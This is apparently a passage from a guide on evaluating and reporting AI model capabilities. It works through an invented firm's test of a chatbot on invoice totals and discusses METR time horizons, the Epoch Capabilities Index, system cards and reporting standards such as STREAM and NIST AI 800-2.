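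The firm may also be able to get more done than a low point on the curve suggests. The chatbot totalled only 22% of 80-line invoices correctly in one go. If the firm split each invoice into eight parts of ten lines, and the chatbot got each part right 98% of the time, all eight would be right about 85% of the time, assuming independent errors and ignoring any errors in discounts or in adding the parts together. The curve therefore describes the chatbot's performance under one set of conditions.

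When a model succeeds at the highest level tested, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one and would have needed more hard tasks to do so. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably, but had to rely on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Fitting a curve to such results would still have produced a time horizon, but the number would have come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

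Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than 30 hours, the top of the older METR range, to continue the straight line. The next stretch could be steep, or it could be flat like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement. Only results on longer tasks can show which, and those tasks take a lot of skilled work to time. Timing four people on a month-long task would take four person-months.

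METR's chart is best known for a separate use, extrapolating over time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The trend is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis in several ways, and the time it takes for horizons to double never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't affect the doubling time, because the ratio between horizons stays the same. For example, 5 and 12 hours become 10 and 24.

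An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For instance, if METR had hired stronger people for its harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Cotra's forecast shows that the trend is useful for forecasting but unreliable. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth had perhaps been faster recently, so Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours, with the middle 60% of possibilities between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low, though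 the measurements were by then too uncertain to show by how much.

The forecast was about tasks like METR's, so even an accurate one would not have shown how well the model would handle the invented firm's accounts. If the firm ever starts sending 160-line invoices, it would be easier to write twenty, check the totals in a spreadsheet and run the model on them.

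## Reporting the result

The invented firm's manager saw none of the testing and has to decide from a written report whether to use the chatbot. If the report leaves too much out, the manager can't tell whether the test was any good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has this problem when it reviews published benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group had recently verified one benchmark, graded three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

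### What to report and why

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | The provider may later put a different model behind the same name |
| Task domain, and how the tester drew the items | Hand-picked items are a poor guide to the rest of the domain |
| The exact prompt and the number of worked examples | Readers can rerun the test and judge whether users would write anything similar |
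| Tools, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, time or money | A model with a calculator or a much larger budget is in effect a different system |
| Attempts per item | Without it, one success in one try looks the same as one success in twenty |
| Every attempt, including crashes, refusals and abandoned prompts | Leaving some out usually raises the score |
| Counts at each level of difficulty, with intervals | An average hides where the model starts to fail, and a bare percentage hides how few items it rests on |
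| Marking method | Scripts misread right answers, and markers with a stake in the result can be generous |
| Checks for contamination | The model may have recalled the answers |
| Typical failures, beside any showcased success | Readers tend to assume that a success on display is typical |

Counting every attempt takes judgement. The firm's chatbot got 184 of 250 totals right on the first run, or 73.6%. If ten of the other 66 runs had crashed, dropping them would raise the rate to 76.7%. That might be fair if the office's internet connection had failed. Refusals should still count, because an employee whose request was refused would have no total. The report should give the number of crashes and refusals so that readers can calculate the rate either way.

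Showcased successes also need a count of attempts, like the 4,000 or so problems behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

### Guidance and shared formats

NIST published AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, as a draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The practices are voluntary, but other evaluators already refer to the draft. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international measurement network whose advice on temperature came up at the start, doesn't cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. For tests of agents, NAAIMES refers readers to NIST's draft, among other documents. Princeton University researchers drew NIST's attention to their findings on the reliability of agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

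The 2025 STREAM standard is for the reports that developers publish with new models, starting with tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to disclose what a test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Including that last item would improve most reports. The invented firm could do so by stating that it required 98% and what it will do now that the chatbot has fallen short.

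STREAM's organisers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers can use the standard to write their reports, and outsiders to check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent releases with STREAM. It notes that several developers already share details with government institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives similar advice for evaluations of any kind. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform, then document their metrics, data and procedure.

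Other readers want to recalculate the results, and a shared file format helps them do so. EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever* is a public database with a standard format for results from leaderboards, papers and local tests, including results for single items. According to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the project started in February 2026, and developers and outside evaluators can submit results and have the scores appear on a model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The web-publishing project Drupal has a proposal to adopt the format, partly because it has a standard place to record the versions of the model, dataset, marking rules and testing software.

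NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* records one attempt on each line of a file and requires only a score and a number identifying the problem. That is enough to compare two models problem by problem, but a reader who wants to check the marking also needs the model's reply and the expected answer. OpenEval, a similar project, stores the item and the responses together with the statistics.

Complete reporting doesn't make a poor test good, because a developer could fill in every field for a benchmark whose items don't represent the task domain. Of the three, STREAM is the most useful for deciding whether to believe a claim about a dangerous ability, and Every Eval Ever is the most useful for reanalysing the data. The invented firm can borrow from both by writing one paragraph for the manager and attaching a spreadsheet with a row for each attempt.

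### One number or a profile

The manager may ask for a single figure. So do many people who follow AI, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that works like item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of items:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

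Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the available scores and requires results on at least four benchmarks for each model.

ECI scores have no meaning in isolation. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The same ECI gap can correspond to a large or small difference in benchmark scores, depending on the benchmark. Suppose two models have ECI scores of 166 and 164, and two invented benchmarks each have *α* = 0.1. If the first benchmark has difficulty 165, the formula predicts scores of 52.5% and 47.5%, a gap of five points. If the second has difficulty 120, the formula predicts about 99% for both models, with a gap of 0.2 points.

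Epoch gives several reasons for using one number:

- It allows comparisons between models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the two. Epoch AI also expects it to show changes in the pace of progress over longer periods than a single benchmark can cover.
- Benchmarks mostly agree. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different ones.
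- A single dimension captures much of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one weighted sum of benchmark scores accounted for about half the variance, and nearly everything else looked like noise.

This evidence is better for comparing models over years than for choosing among current ones. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when models are years apart, because a much newer model is better at almost everything. The analysis of variance also used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

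The analysis found one other pattern, in which some models were relatively good at using computers and working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. An overall index discards such differences, so a programmer who relies on it can pick the model with the lower software score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

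Even the overall lead was fragile. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166. Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Here the change was as large as Astra's original lead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

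Sources also disagree about what a point on the scale means. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, and compares the ECI to IQ. The objection seems right, because stretching the top of the scale and adjusting the formula's curves to match would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. The data can support the order of the models, but the equal spacing comes from the choice of formula.

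Whether an index helps predict performance on a new task depends on why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch's essay on Claudiness suggests that one underlying ability may improve all of them, or that developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In the first case, a high ECI is good evidence that a model can total invoices, but in the second it is good evidence only if some developer has worked on something similar. Epoch leans slightly towards separate abilities but calls its evidence weak.

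A profile keeps information that readers with other needs can use. The invented chatbot's weighted success rate, 89.8%, applies only to the firm's own mix of invoices. Suppose a builders' merchant sends mostly long ones: 10% each at 5 and 10 lines, 20% each at 20 and 40, and 40% at 80. The merchant can calculate an expected success rate of 58% from the five separate rates, but not from the 89.8%. A report can give one number for a decision it has defined, as long as it gives the profile alongside.

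### An index inside a system card

Large developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. The newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that the term has no fixed meaning. One company may use it for a description of a whole application, and another for a report on a model's test results, safeguards and release decision. The article adds that the NTIA, a US government agency, found such documents difficult to compare because they varied so much in breadth and depth.

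The data behind a measure is worth checking. One measure connected with Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic adapted for its own use. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

Judged against the list above, the measure does well on method, since Epoch's approach and code are public, but less well on the items. Outsiders can't examine most of the benchmarks, so they can't judge what task domain the items represent or how good the marking is. They also have to trust Anthropic to have kept the private items out of its training data. Like any index, the measure doesn't give success rates by difficulty or show typical failures.

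It would be a mistake to compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the same number can mean different things on the two scales. The internal index is better suited to comparing Anthropic's models with each other.

### How readers misread METR's chart

A carefully documented measure can still mislead people. METR's time horizon has a precise definition and published intervals, but people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's November 2026 article on the updated chart. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the same magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph", as quoted by the writer Derek Thompson.

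Newsroom America's own summary contains a probable example. It says the original chart showed that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every four months. This omits the 50% success rate, and the period also seems to be wrong. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the chart's limitations, written by one of the researchers behind it. The list gives the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months, and adds that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Four months is therefore a fair description of recent growth, but not of the original trend. The difference matters for forecasts because horizons would grow eightfold in a year if they doubled every four months, but only a little over threefold at the long-run rate.

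The METR researcher's list includes several other misreadings:

- People treat the estimates as precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
- People apply the horizon to other kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would then have one of three to seven and a half minutes on those tasks.
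- People assume they can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much people can automate either, because the remaining failures may be more complicated to fix.

Errors can also build up when converting one measure into another. When Epoch launched the ECI, it found that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the two-point change in Fable 5.1's score would lengthen its estimated horizon by about 32% with no change in the model. Naam's factor of 133 came from such a conversion, using the best models available in September. When he matched the models, the factor was 33.

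Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how well the method fits the data. Few headline readers will look at those plots, so the main sentence has to be hard to misread on its own. One could write, "On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time when the work takes a skilled person around five hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from two hours to twenty." Unlike "Claude has a five-hour time horizon", this sentence gives the domain, the success rate and the uncertainty.

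### The finished invoice report

The invented firm has meanwhile run each of its 250 invoices three more times. Its report, with an invented version number and dates, fits in one paragraph:

> On 9 and 10 November 2026, the accounts office tested version 4.1 of the chatbot on 250 invoices from the past twelve months. It drew 50 at random at each of five lengths and pasted them in as text, without their totals. The attached prompt states the rounding rule, asks for working on each line and contains no worked examples. The office chose this prompt from three, using 25 other invoices. The chatbot had no calculator or other tools, and the reply limit left room for 80 lines of working. A script compared each total with a spreadsheet, to the cent, and an employee read any reply that the script could not mark. The firm has never published the invoices. On the first run, the chatbot got 50 out of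 50 right at 5 lines (95% interval 93–100%), 49 at 10 lines (90–100%), 44 at 20 lines (76–94%), 30 at 40 lines (46–72%) and 11 at 80 lines (13–35%). Weighted by the firm's mix of invoices, the success rate is 89.8% (85–91%), below the 98% the firm requires. The office ran every invoice four times and counted every run. All four runs were right on 50, 46, 36, 17 and 2 invoices, from the shortest length to the longest. In a separate trial, the chatbot added a credit note instead of subtracting it, six times out of six. The office did not test scanned invoices or foreign currencies. Employees should keep totalling all invoices themselves until a test on new short invoices shows whether the chatbot can handle those.

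The colleague claimed that the chatbot "can do the firm's invoicing arithmetic". The observation behind the claim holds up well, since the chatbot got all 200 runs on five-line invoices right. But the colleague had no evidence about longer invoices, which the chatbot often gets wrong. A single check by hand can also mislead. Of the 184 invoices that the chatbot got right on the first run, it got 33 wrong at least once in the next three runs, so an employee who tried one of those 33 only once would have trusted the chatbot too much.

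The report also lets the manager work out the cost. If the firm sends 2,000 invoices a year, a success rate of 89.8% would mean about 204 wrong totals. At 50 euros each, these would cost 10,200 euros, while the chatbot would save only 2,000 euros in wages. Using it only for invoices of about 5 or 10 lines looks better. At the observed rates, it would save 1,400 euros in wages and make ten mistakes costing 500 euros. If both true rates were at the bottom of their intervals, which is unlikely, it would make 113 mistakes costing 5,650 euros. The office therefore wants another test before it lets the chatbot handle even short invoices.

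### Writing about a single example

Often a writer has only one example and no time to run a test. The writer can still report the example accurately by stating what was tried, how many times, and what is still unknown.

| What the writer has | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| One success in one try | "Version 4.1 of the chatbot correctly totalled a five-line invoice on Monday. The office tried one invoice, once. It does not know how the chatbot would do on a second try or on a longer invoice." |
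| One success after several tries | "The chatbot got the total right on the third of three tries, using the same prompt each time." |
| One failure | "The chatbot got the total wrong on its only try. The office has not tried another prompt." |
| Somebody else's example | "A user posted a correct total from the chatbot, but did not say how many attempts it took." |

The past tense helps because "the chatbot totalled an invoice" only describes an event, while "the chatbot can total invoices" is a claim about ability that needs to be tested. Saying that it "can't" after one failure also needs testing. If the example comes from somebody else, the writer should ask for the exact prompt and the number of attempts before publishing, and tell readers if the person didn't answer.
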